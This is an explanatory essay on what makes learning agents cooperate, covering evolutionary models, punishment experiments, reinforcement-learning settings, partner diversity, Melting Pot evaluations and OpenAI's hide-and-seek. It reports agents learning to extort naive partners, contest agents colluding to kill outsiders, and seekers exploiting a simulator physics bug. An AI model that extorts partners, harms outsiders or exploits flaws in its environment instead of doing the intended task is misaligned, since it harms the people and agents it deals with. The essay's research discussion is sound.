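In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled the evolution of what they called parochial altruism, the combination of kindness to one's own group and hostility to others. Their agents were either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant or hostile towards others. Altruists did worse than selfish members of their own group, and hostile agents gave up the gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders. But hostile agents started wars, and groups with many altruistic fighters tended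 to win them. Under conditions meant to resemble those of early humans, neither altruism nor hostility could survive alone, but the two could evolve together.

The model explains how war could have sustained altruism, but it doesn't show that altruism needs war. The result depends on altruists doing worse than other members of their own group. If reputation or repeated dealings already make helping worthwhile within the group, cooperation can survive without war.

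One experiment suggests that the presence of another group can change how people punish members of their own. Espín and colleagues ran a single-round public goods game with 320 people in southern Spain, some of them *Gitanos* (Spanish Roma) and some from the majority population. In groups made up only of *Gitanos*, members did not punish free riders. In mixed groups, both *Gitanos* and non-*Gitanos* punished *Gitano* free riders harshly. Simple favouritism would have led *Gitanos* to go easy on their own free riders in mixed groups too. Espín and colleagues think *Gitanos* were protecting their group's identity.

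### Whether a designer can separate these traits

Cooperation doesn't always need punishment. The snowflake yeast and Waibel and colleagues' robots couldn't punish anyone, and relatedness was enough to keep them cooperating. People can also cooperate well without punishment. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports public goods games played by 7,100 participants under 360 conditions, which varied 14 features such as group size, game length and whether players could talk. In the main set of experiments, players contributed an average of 73% of their money when they couldn't punish and 80% when they could.

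Punishment left groups worse off on average once the costs of punishing were counted. On a scale where 0 is what groups earn when nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn when everybody contributes everything, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. A second set of experiments found a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could have been due to chance. The effect varied widely within those experiments. Punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of conditions and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

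Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of whether punishment helped. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Talking may help groups agree on what deserves punishment and who will carry it out. In Baum and Richerson (2025), *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten students could exchange messages, and punishment worked better when more of them took part in it. Coordinated punishment of defectors developed over successive groups, as either written advice or returning members passed on experience.

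The effects of punishment are hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how well groups would do under new conditions when punishment was allowed. The experts' average forecast was barely better than always guessing the overall mean, and none of the 553 people beat a fairly simple statistical model. A developer's intuition about whether to let agents punish each other is unlikely to be much better.

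The type of task also matters. In the same Southern European population where antisocial punishment had damaged cooperation, Fatas and Mateu ran a game in which the smallest contribution determined what everyone received. Participants punished less, contributions rose substantially, and groups were better off. A free rider in that game can't profit from others' contributions, so changing the task removed much of the conflict that punishment was meant to control.

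Other changes increase antisocial punishment without altering the basic dilemma. *The cost of noise* reports an increase when chance affected the outcome of punishment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* that it also increased when participants had to memorise numbers during the game, although this did not change how much they punished free riders. The two kinds of punishment can therefore vary separately, which is encouraging for a designer who wants only free riders to be punished, but small disturbances can also increase antisocial punishment.

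Giving agents no means of harming each other is the surest way to prevent punishment in training, but it doesn't teach them restraint. They may behave differently once they can retaliate, just as Waibel and colleagues' unrelated robots stopped cooperating when they could work alone. A developer would need to test the agents with the ability to harm each other before concluding that they were peaceful.

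Hostility to outsiders may be easier to avoid. It is advantageous in Choi and Bowles's model because groups can fight, but groups can also compete without meeting, as Hammerschmidt and colleagues' bacterial mats did. A developer could keep groups of agents apart and copy agents from the groups that cooperated best. These agents would have had no chance to gain from attacking outsiders, but also no practice in treating them well.

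## How seeds, settings and reward scales decide whether learning agents cooperate

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how fast the agents learn, how much they explore, how much weight they give to later rewards and how large their neural networks are. These settings do not change the rules or payoffs of the game, but some of them can still determine whether agents cooperate.

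### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in two simple games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the other agent is gone. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf catches it, each wolf within a certain radius of the prey receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that radius.

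Defection meant firing often in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack. After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was bigger or the radius was wider. Some wolves met up before the chase, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

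Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves.

| What they increased | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (weight on later rewards) | More defection | More defection |
| Amount of stored experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Size of the neural network | More defection | Less defection |

A higher discount factor probably increased aggression in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. When apples grew back very fast, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack, since one agent could not collect all the apples.

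Network size had opposite effects in the two games because the behaviour that was harder to learn differed between them. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so larger networks made agents better at attacking. Coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so larger networks helped wolves cooperate. This difference doesn't appear in the payoffs. When Leibo and colleagues treated each learned policy as a single move and measured what it earned against the others, they found prisoner's dilemmas in both games.

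### The scale of the rewards

Many agents choose between actions by a softmax rule, which favours the action with the higher estimated value but sometimes picks another. With two actions, the probability of choosing the better one is

1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)),

where g is the gap between the two estimated values and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. If cooperating looks better by 0.5 and the temperature is 0.5, the agent cooperates 73% of the time. If the developer multiplies every payoff by ten and the estimates grow to match, the gap becomes 5 and the agent cooperates more than 99.99% of the time.

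Scaling up the payoffs doesn't change any best reply or the threshold for sustaining cooperation in a repeated game, which depends only on ratios of payoff differences. But it greatly changes the behaviour that the agents' partners face. If an agent has four neighbours who each cooperate 73% of the time, all four cooperate in only about 29% of rounds. With the larger payoffs, all four almost always cooperate. A larger scale doesn't in itself favour cooperation, since agents that estimate defection to be better would defect just as consistently.

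Some algorithms are less sensitive to reward scale. Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent makes a fixed share of its moves, ε, at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value, so only the order of the values affects its choice. Scale can still matter through the agent's initial estimates, because an estimate that is optimistic for small payoffs may be pessimistic when payoffs are ten times larger.

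### Patience, and exploration that looks like defection

The minimum discount factor for lasting cooperation depends on how much the agents explore. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two ε-greedy agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only the last round. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 1 and mutual defection pays 0. T and S are again the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator. Cooperation survives mistakes in this game only if both agents learn win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

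Without exploration, defecting once gains T − 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, when both agents defect. The agent multiplies the later loss by its discount factor δ, so cooperating is better if δ exceeds T − 1. With exploration, the condition becomes

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, this gives the following thresholds.

| Share of random moves (ε) | Discount factor that cooperation requires |
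|---|---|
| 0% | Above 0.50 |
| 10% | Above 0.60 |
| 20% | Above 0.73 |
| 30% | Above 0.93 |
| 40% | No discount factor is high enough |

Exploration raises the threshold because a partner can't distinguish a random defection from a deliberate one. If 10% of each agent's moves are random and half of those are cooperative, each agent defects by accident in 5% of rounds. At least one of the two does so in nearly 10% of rounds, which usually leads to a round of mutual defection. These interruptions make future cooperation worth less, so an agent has less to lose by defecting.

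Tit-for-tat is not stable among such learners at any discount factor. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent facing tit-for-tat does better by switching to constant cooperation if it is patient enough, and to constant defection if it is not.

Exploring too little can produce misleading cooperation. Geng and colleagues found that even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, ε-greedy agents with optimistic initial estimates can end up mostly cooperating when their exploration rate, ε, is below 1 − √(c/b), where c and b are the cost and benefit of helping. If the benefit is five times the cost, the threshold is about 55%. The agents try defection too rarely to correct their estimate of its value, and the cooperation disappears when they explore more. A high rate of cooperation in training is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also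 checks what an agent would have earned by defecting.

Studies disagree about whether patience helps cooperation. Two studies of learners with reputations, *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), report more cooperation at higher discount factors, while Leibo and colleagues found less. The results are compatible if patience strengthens whichever behavior brings delayed rewards, which could be building a good reputation or removing a rival from the apple field. Before making agents more patient, a developer would need to know which kind of delayed reward the environment offers.

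### Nine hundred agents sharing one network

Developers often train many agents with a single neural network, so that each agent's experience helps train all the others. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) found that cooperation among such agents collapses when they explore a lot.

Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent could see only its own last move and those of its neighbours. Agents trained for 95,000 steps, choosing moves by softmax with a gradually falling temperature. Weng and Lee then stopped the learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 more steps at a temperature of 0.1. They used 30 seeds for each combination of exploration and payoffs.

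In Weng and Lee's study, agents each got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D. Weng and Lee varied D from 0.1 to 0.4, and average cooperation fell as D rose or as the agents explored more. The more the agents explored, the smaller D had to be for cooperation to stay above 55%.

The value estimates stayed stable, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. Weng and Lee think a single network can't represent so many conflicting experiences. Four cooperative neighbours may indicate lasting cooperation at one stage of training and a run of random moves at another, and the agents could not tell which stage they were in. When Weng and Lee let agents observe both the current temperature and the progress of training, cooperation held steady as exploration rose. Showing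 them only the temperature helped cooperation a little at first but hurt it at high exploration.

Weng and Lee also split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. This partly restored the range of payoffs at which cooperation survived high exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% instead of 55%. Separate networks reduced the further loss of cooperation from exploration, but this is poor evidence that they make agents more cooperative.

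The pattern of connections mattered only in a small-world network, which combines local links with some long-distance ones. There, cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration. In Weng and Lee's results, a random network with four neighbours per agent did almost as well as the grid, although they write in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation. They attribute the small-world result to the long-distance links, but a random network has plenty of those too, so the cause is still unclear.

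Most other settings made no difference to the collapse. Weng and Lee varied the size of the neural network, the amount of stored experience, the discount factor, the loss function and the optimizer, and tried grids of up to 2,500 agents. Larger networks and more stored experience increased cooperation when exploration was low, but cooperation fell as exploration rose in every case. This suggests that cooperation among learning agents does not depend on every detail. In this environment, a developer could concentrate on exploration, payoffs and what the agents observe.

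Reward scale still matters because multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect on softmax choices as dividing the temperature by ten, so how much exploration the agents can tolerate depends on the size of the payoffs. One check is also weaker than Weng and Lee suggest. They report that cooperation still collapsed when trained agents always chose the highest-value action, but they ran this test at a temperature of 1, which makes choices more random than in the main experiment.

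### When noise and variety help

Randomness in the experience that agents learn from can promote cooperation, even though random moves tend to undermine it. Barfuss and Meylahn first simulated pairs of agents that learned from exact averages, as if they had unlimited experience. The pairs differed only in their random initial estimates, and at most 40 to 50% of them learned win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative strategy. When agents learned from samples of a few thousand rounds, more than 80% of 1,000 pairs learned it. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is more stable under noise than the alternatives. If so, sampling errors would dislodge pairs from mutual defection more often than from cooperation.

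Agents that learned from samples needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, and agents that updated after every round needed about a million. Stopping training much sooner would have understated how cooperative both eventually became. Still, few pairs learned to cooperate when exploration made 30% of their moves random.

Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Agents that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller samples, which make learning noisier. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using a quarter of the experience for each update doubles the noise.

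Learning speed also affects whether agents cooperate. In *Emergence of cooperation*, raising the learning rate at a discount factor of 0.9 turned a highly cooperative population into one that always defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that differences in speed between agents can determine the outcome even when the average speed stays the same.

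Each of the 2,500 agents had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. At every step, each agent played everyone and adjusted both probabilities in the direction that would most increase its own payoff. If partners are r more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, an extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and returns b × r on average. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's payoff only if r exceeds c/b, which was one half in the main simulations.

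When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defections. In the mixed population, the slow learners were still strongly inclined to return cooperation at that point, and there were enough of them to make cooperating worthwhile for the rest. Populations with varied rates could also recover from disturbances, which Wolfe and Plotkin proved is impossible for populations with uniform rates.

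### An algorithm that depends on how agents store their policies

Some researchers try to make cooperation more reliable by changing the learning algorithm. An agent using learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) predicts how its partner will learn from the agent's behaviour, and uses that prediction to update its own policy. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where ordinary learners end up always defecting.

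Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that this success depends on how an agent stores its policy. In their simplest test, a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. When each probability depended on its own number in a table, and the learning settings were well tuned, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. The researchers then mixed the numbers so that changing one shifted all five probabilities. The agents could still represent the same policies, but they did not learn tit-for-tat in any of the 20 runs. When neural networks replaced the tables, LOLA failed if the gains from cooperation were small.

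The failure arises because LOLA measures each step by how much the stored numbers change, not by how much behaviour changes. Suppose an agent stores a number x, and its chance of cooperating depends on 10x instead of x. Every policy is still available, but a change in x now has ten times the effect. The slope that guides learning is also ten times as steep, so a step with the same learning rate changes behaviour about 100 times as much. Two neural networks that behave identically can likewise behave very differently after one update because their weights were different.

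Zhao and colleagues developed an alternative, POLA, that limits how much behaviour changes at each step. Agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat whether their policies were stored as tables or neural networks, and POLA was only slightly less successful when the researchers mixed the numbers that define a policy. It usually needs much more simulated play and has more settings to tune, but it shows that better algorithms can remove some of this fragility. Adding a reward for fairness is another remedy, though it is closer to training agents to cooperate directly.

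### What an average over seeds can hide

Barfuss and Meylahn ran 1,000 pairs of agents, so they could report the share that reached each strategy. Larger agents take far more computation to train, so researchers may run only three to five seeds and report the average. If three of five runs end in full cooperation and two in full defection, the average cooperation rate is 60%, the same as if agents cooperated 60% of the time in every run. A developer could keep one of the fully cooperative runs in the first case but would have none to keep in the second.

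An experiment with few seeds can also miss one of the outcomes entirely. The table shows the probability that every run succeeds, for different underlying failure rates.

| Share of runs that fail | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% |

If one run in five fails, a team that uses three seeds is slightly more likely than not to see no failures.

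Running more seeds doesn't solve the problem if researchers publish only the average. Weng and Lee used 30 seeds and took the smooth decline in average cooperation as evidence that the collapse was systematic, not the result of occasional failed runs. But the average would also decline smoothly if each run either kept or lost cooperation and the share that lost it gradually increased, so we can't tell from their averages which happened.

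Counting the runs that reach each outcome shows how reliably cooperation emerges. Zhao and colleagues reported the percentage of runs that found tit-for-tat. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) gives the number of seeds, usually out of ten, that produced a coherent travelling pattern. These counts measure how agents move, not whether they cooperate, but a developer could use a similar table for cooperation to estimate how many runs to plan for.

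Even five seeds can be enough to detect a large effect. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid, where they could hunt a stag together for 25 points each or gather plants for 2. An agent that met the stag alone lost a point. When the stag moved towards the nearest agent, pairs learned to hunt together much of the time. When it moved at random, they almost always ended up gathering plants in three of the four versions of the game. Searching for better learning settings and training for 12 times as long did not restore joint hunting.

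The seed mattered more when a single policy controlled both agents. In that setup, runs of the same game ended with very different strategies, even in the version with the fewest random elements.

Joint hunting was still possible in the three versions where it had failed. Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for plants and added a small penalty for delay during the first half of training, then restored the original rules for the second half. These agents kept hunting together often enough to earn about 8 to 15 points each, depending on the version, while agents trained under the original rules throughout earned about 2. A developer can therefore give agents a better starting point than a random one by training them first in an easier environment.

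## How the choice of training partners decides whether agents cooperate

An agent's partners are part of its environment, and a developer can choose them as freely as the payoffs. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that this choice can decide whether selfish agents cooperate or defect, even with a standard learning algorithm and no reward for cooperation.

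### A mixed pool of partners

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each time an agent cooperated, it lost 1 point and its partner gained 2. Each agent was a small neural network that could use the whole history of the game. It played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed strategy based only on the previous round, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents could infer which kind of partner they faced only from its moves.

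The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes, using ten seeds. When they removed the fixed strategies, so that an agent trained only with another learner, both ended up defecting. The learners also ended up defecting against each other when the fixed strategies stayed in the pool but agents received a description of their partner before the game. The description gave a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or identified the partner as another learner.

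The fixed partners helped agents learn to cooperate because they were varied, not because they rewarded cooperation. They played random strategies, few of which respond strongly enough to a partner's behaviour to make cooperating worthwhile. Against about 93% of these strategies, an agent that always defects earns more over a long game than one that always cooperates.

### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

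Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of three steps, and ran a separate experiment on each. They first trained agents only against random fixed strategies. An agent that isn't told which of these strategies it faces does best by watching its partner and adjusting. The trained agents did this within a single game, settling on the best reply to each strategy. Their network weights didn't change during the game, so they adjusted only by responding to the history of moves, which researchers call in-context learning.

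An agent that adapts to its partner is open to extortion. Suppose the partner cooperates 70% of the time after the agent cooperates, and never after the agent defects. Each time the agent cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 1.4 on average, so it will learn to cooperate every time, even though it gains only 0.4 points from doing so.

| Partner's behaviour | Partner's points per round | Extorting agent's points per round |
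|---|---|---|
| Always defects | About 0 | About 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0.4 | 1.3 |

If both agents always cooperated, each would earn 1 point per round. To see whether agents would discover extortion, the researchers froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into lopsided cooperation. It earned about 1.25 points per round when trained with a standard algorithm, and about 0.9 with the researchers' own algorithm, which predicts how the game will continue.

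Two extorting agents then played each other and kept learning. In the simplified example, each now faces a partner that returns 70% of its cooperation, so each gains by cooperating more. Similarly, in the experiment, the agents got each other to cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced the more cooperative behaviour across games.

A mixed pool maintains all these pressures at once, which suggests why the two altered pools failed. Without varied partners, agents have no reason to learn to adapt. If agents know who they are playing, they can choose a reply to each fixed strategy without observing it first, and they can treat games against other learners as a separate case in which nobody adapts during the game.

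The last step, in which extorting agents learn to cooperate with each other, is the least reliable. With the standard algorithm, pairs of these agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some could later fall back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Agents trained with the same algorithm did learn to cooperate in the full mixed pool. Regular games against fixed strategies may have kept them adaptable, though the experiments don't test this separately.

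### Partners that learn more slowly or more quickly

The explanation builds on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), which used two types of learner. Naive agents considered only the current game and updated their policies after each batch of games. Learning-aware agents could remember a whole series of games and updated only at the end of it, aiming for the highest total reward over the series. They could therefore learn how their treatment of a naive partner affected the way it behaved later.

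Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion met, they moved towards cooperation. Pools that contained both types reached cooperation across 32 seeds, while pools of learning-aware agents alone stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues think that agents in the uniform pools could not watch a partner learn, and so could not discover that their own behaviour might improve their partner's.

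This also helps to explain the mixed results of LOLA, the algorithm whose success depended on how agents stored their policies. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some number of learning steps. With few steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes easy to extort, so both agents learn to extort, neither gives way, and both earn little.

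Meulemans and colleagues also tried a more complex game called CleanUp-lite, in which two agents share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and stop growing once there are three patches. Either agent can clean the river, but each would prefer to pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can also zap its partner, freezing the partner for five steps.

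After training with both naive and learning-aware partners, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other, zapped less and earned more than agents trained with earlier algorithms. When paired with naive agents, they got their partners to do more of the cleaning. But the naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping. These results come from five seeds.

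### A simple recipe, or one more condition

Weis and colleagues present partner diversity as a scalable way to produce cooperation. Language models already adapt to what they read and train on very varied material, so ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners might be enough for them to learn to cooperate. Random strategies take almost no compute to generate. The method also seems to depend less on favorable starting conditions than many other methods. In the analysis by Meulemans and colleagues, permanent defection by everyone was no longer stable in a mixed pool, and agents that began as defectors learned to cooperate.

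On a less hopeful reading, the partner pool is one more thing that a developer has to get exactly right. The two altered pools each removed something completely, so we can't tell from them how much variety is enough, or how much an agent can know about its partner before cooperation fails. The algorithm also still matters in a diverse pool. When Meulemans and colleagues used M-FOS, an earlier learning-aware algorithm, to train the same kind of network in a mixed pool, the whole group fell into defection. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game compared with later ones, which was enough to hide the benefit of influencing a partner.

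Keeping agents from knowing who their partners are may be the hardest condition to maintain. A developer can withhold names during training, but deployed agents will often know which company or person they are dealing with. A capable agent might also recognise a copy of itself from its first few moves or words, which would be almost as informative as a label. The fixed length of the game is a similar problem because cooperation breaks down among agents that know which round is last. Weis and colleagues found 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent could count the rounds.

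Other work supports the idea that partners matter, without settling how precise the mix must be. Bowen Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) varied agents' rewards instead of their strategies. Agents received random shares of each other's rewards, so a partner might be a friend or a rival, and they were uncertain what those shares were. They learned to return favours, respond to reputations and form teams. Uncertainty about partners again went together with cooperation, both in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in more complex environments. But some agents were directly rewarded for their partners' success during training, which moves the method a little closer to rewarding cooperation.

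The mix of partners can matter too. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) modelled a population with reputations and two groups of unequal size. If the majority defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority did not prevent cooperation within the majority. When cooperation brought only small benefits, the reinforcement learning agents ended up cooperating only if some of them cooperated at the start.

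So far, the evidence suggests that agents trained with diverse partners can learn to cooperate without a specially designed algorithm, at least in a simple game. Partner diversity is easy to arrange during training, but it is much harder to guarantee that agents will stay as uncertain about their partners afterwards. This matters most if the agents keep learning.

Even where the method works, the resulting cooperation need not involve any goodwill. The agents cooperate because their partners can punish defection. An agent whose partner always cooperates does best by defecting every time, which earns 2 points per round instead of 1. The agents in the mixed pool defected heavily once they recognised a fixed strategy that was unlike tit-for-tat, and the learning-aware agents kept exploiting naive ones. Such an agent might also exploit a patient person who forgave every defection.

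### Testing agents with strangers

Researchers at DeepMind built a set of tests called Melting Pot to measure how trained agents behave with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to one faced by a company making self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with other drivers in either case.

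A developer trains a group of agents in one of the Melting Pot games. The tests then place some of those agents in the same game with unfamiliar ones, which the test designers have trained separately to behave in particular ways. For example, one cleans the river only when others are cleaning. The agents do not learn during the tests. In some tests the developer's agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive. In others they are the minority and have to fit in with the majority's habits. Another type of test fills every place with copies of a single agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

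*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, calls the ability it measures social generalisation. Its tests assume that agents already know their physical environment, and change only which other agents are present. Passing them is therefore weaker evidence of a cooperative disposition than cooperating with strangers in an unfamiliar environment would be.

The first version had more than 80 tests across 21 games. Several algorithms that did well with their training partners did poorly with strangers. In a stag hunt, for example, two of the algorithms scored about as well in training whether agents shared all their rewards or kept their own. But with strangers, the agents trained on shared rewards did little better than agents that moved at random. Defectors exploited them because they had met only cooperators in training and had not learned to protect themselves.

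Training on shared rewards was a mistake in some games, but in Clean Up, the larger game on which CleanUp-lite is based, only agents trained this way did significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that good agents will need to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation. However, they trained each algorithm only once per game, so some of the differences between algorithms may be due to the random seed.

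In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did badly when every player was a copy of the same agent, though they did well in the other tests. Some had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

### What the contests found

More than 100 teams entered a Melting Pot contest in 2023. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final, which used four games and 51 tests that the teams had not seen. Eight of them beat the best earlier result. The winning entry used rules that its designers had written by hand for each game, including code to tell their own agents from strangers, and involved no learning.

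High scores often came at the strangers' expense, because the contest ranked entries by what their own agents earned. In a game about claiming land, two agents from the same entry killed the only outsider and then divided the territory peacefully between themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that agents with hand-written rules did especially severe harm to strangers, but learning agents also tended to cooperate within their own group and neglect everyone else.

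*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to estimate which abilities contributed to the scores. The leading entries gained much of their advantage in tests that didn't require cooperative skills. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at returning favours and following conventions. These estimates are rough because some of the abilities were needed in only a few tests.

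*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later contest for agents built on language models. The agents talked with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar settings, in situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. They averaged 43% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice versions, which suggests that the agents were tailored too closely to those situations. All the entries ran on the same small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the gap between practice and test is the same problem that Melting Pot had revealed in agents trained from scratch.

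Trivedi and colleagues recommend also measuring how a group of agents affects the unfamiliar agents it plays with. The original Melting Pot experiments included such a measure. Agents trained on shared rewards usually scored lower than selfish agents, but the unfamiliar agents that played with them scored higher on average. A developer who kept only the highest scorers would therefore tend to discard the agents that were better for the agents they played with.

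## Open-ended multi-agent training and the social skills it produces

When an agent's partners keep learning, the problem it faces keeps changing. Some researchers hope to use this to make training open-ended, so that agents continue to develop new abilities without anyone designing new tasks. Ngo's proposal starts from this kind of process.

### How one social problem creates the next

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with the board game Go. Someone playing alone to surround as much territory as possible does best by placing stones along the edge of the board. Once the player has found this solution, they have nothing left to learn. When an opponent also places stones, the same goal leads to a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

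An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another. It can arise from competition, because when one player finds a better strategy, the other has to find a new response. It can also arise from cooperation. A village that shares a pasture may start punishing people who overgraze it, but then everyone would rather someone else did the punishing. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma tends to create another, so groups keep having to invent new institutions. They propose that intelligence grew in nature through such sequences, without anyone designing the tasks.

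Progress isn't guaranteed, because players in a game like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same strategies forever. Successful programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play) usually avoid this by also playing many of their older versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people escaped such cycles because culture preserves earlier discoveries, and they doubt that autocurricula alone would provide enough variety.

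The hypothesis also doesn't predict that agents will become kinder. Leibo and colleagues describe one theory in which human intelligence grew because people had to manipulate each other to rise in a dominance hierarchy, which became harder as their rivals became cleverer. In another, groups killed their most aggressive members so regularly that people evolved to be more tolerant.

Social training can produce general capability, social skill or a cooperative disposition. General capability is the ability to solve problems, including those that involve nobody else. Social skill is the ability to work out what others think and want, and to bargain with, persuade or deceive them. Someone can have a lot of social skill and very little disposition to cooperate, as a successful con artist does.

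### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock objects in place so that the other team could not move them. At every step, each hider earned 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both.

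| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
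| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth exploited a quirk of the simulator that let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move it while staying on top. Some hiders also learned to leave the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. If a simulated society had a flaw that let agents benefit without cooperating, agents trained at this scale might well find it.

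The sequence was fairly robust as long as the arena varied from game to game. Fewer strategies emerged when it varied less. Runs that used a quarter or less of the usual amount of experience per update never reached the fourth strategy.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful beyond hide-and-seek. They gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had been trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three tasks, though not by much. They learned one of the other two, building a shelter around an object, slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, even though they had spent millions of games building shelters.

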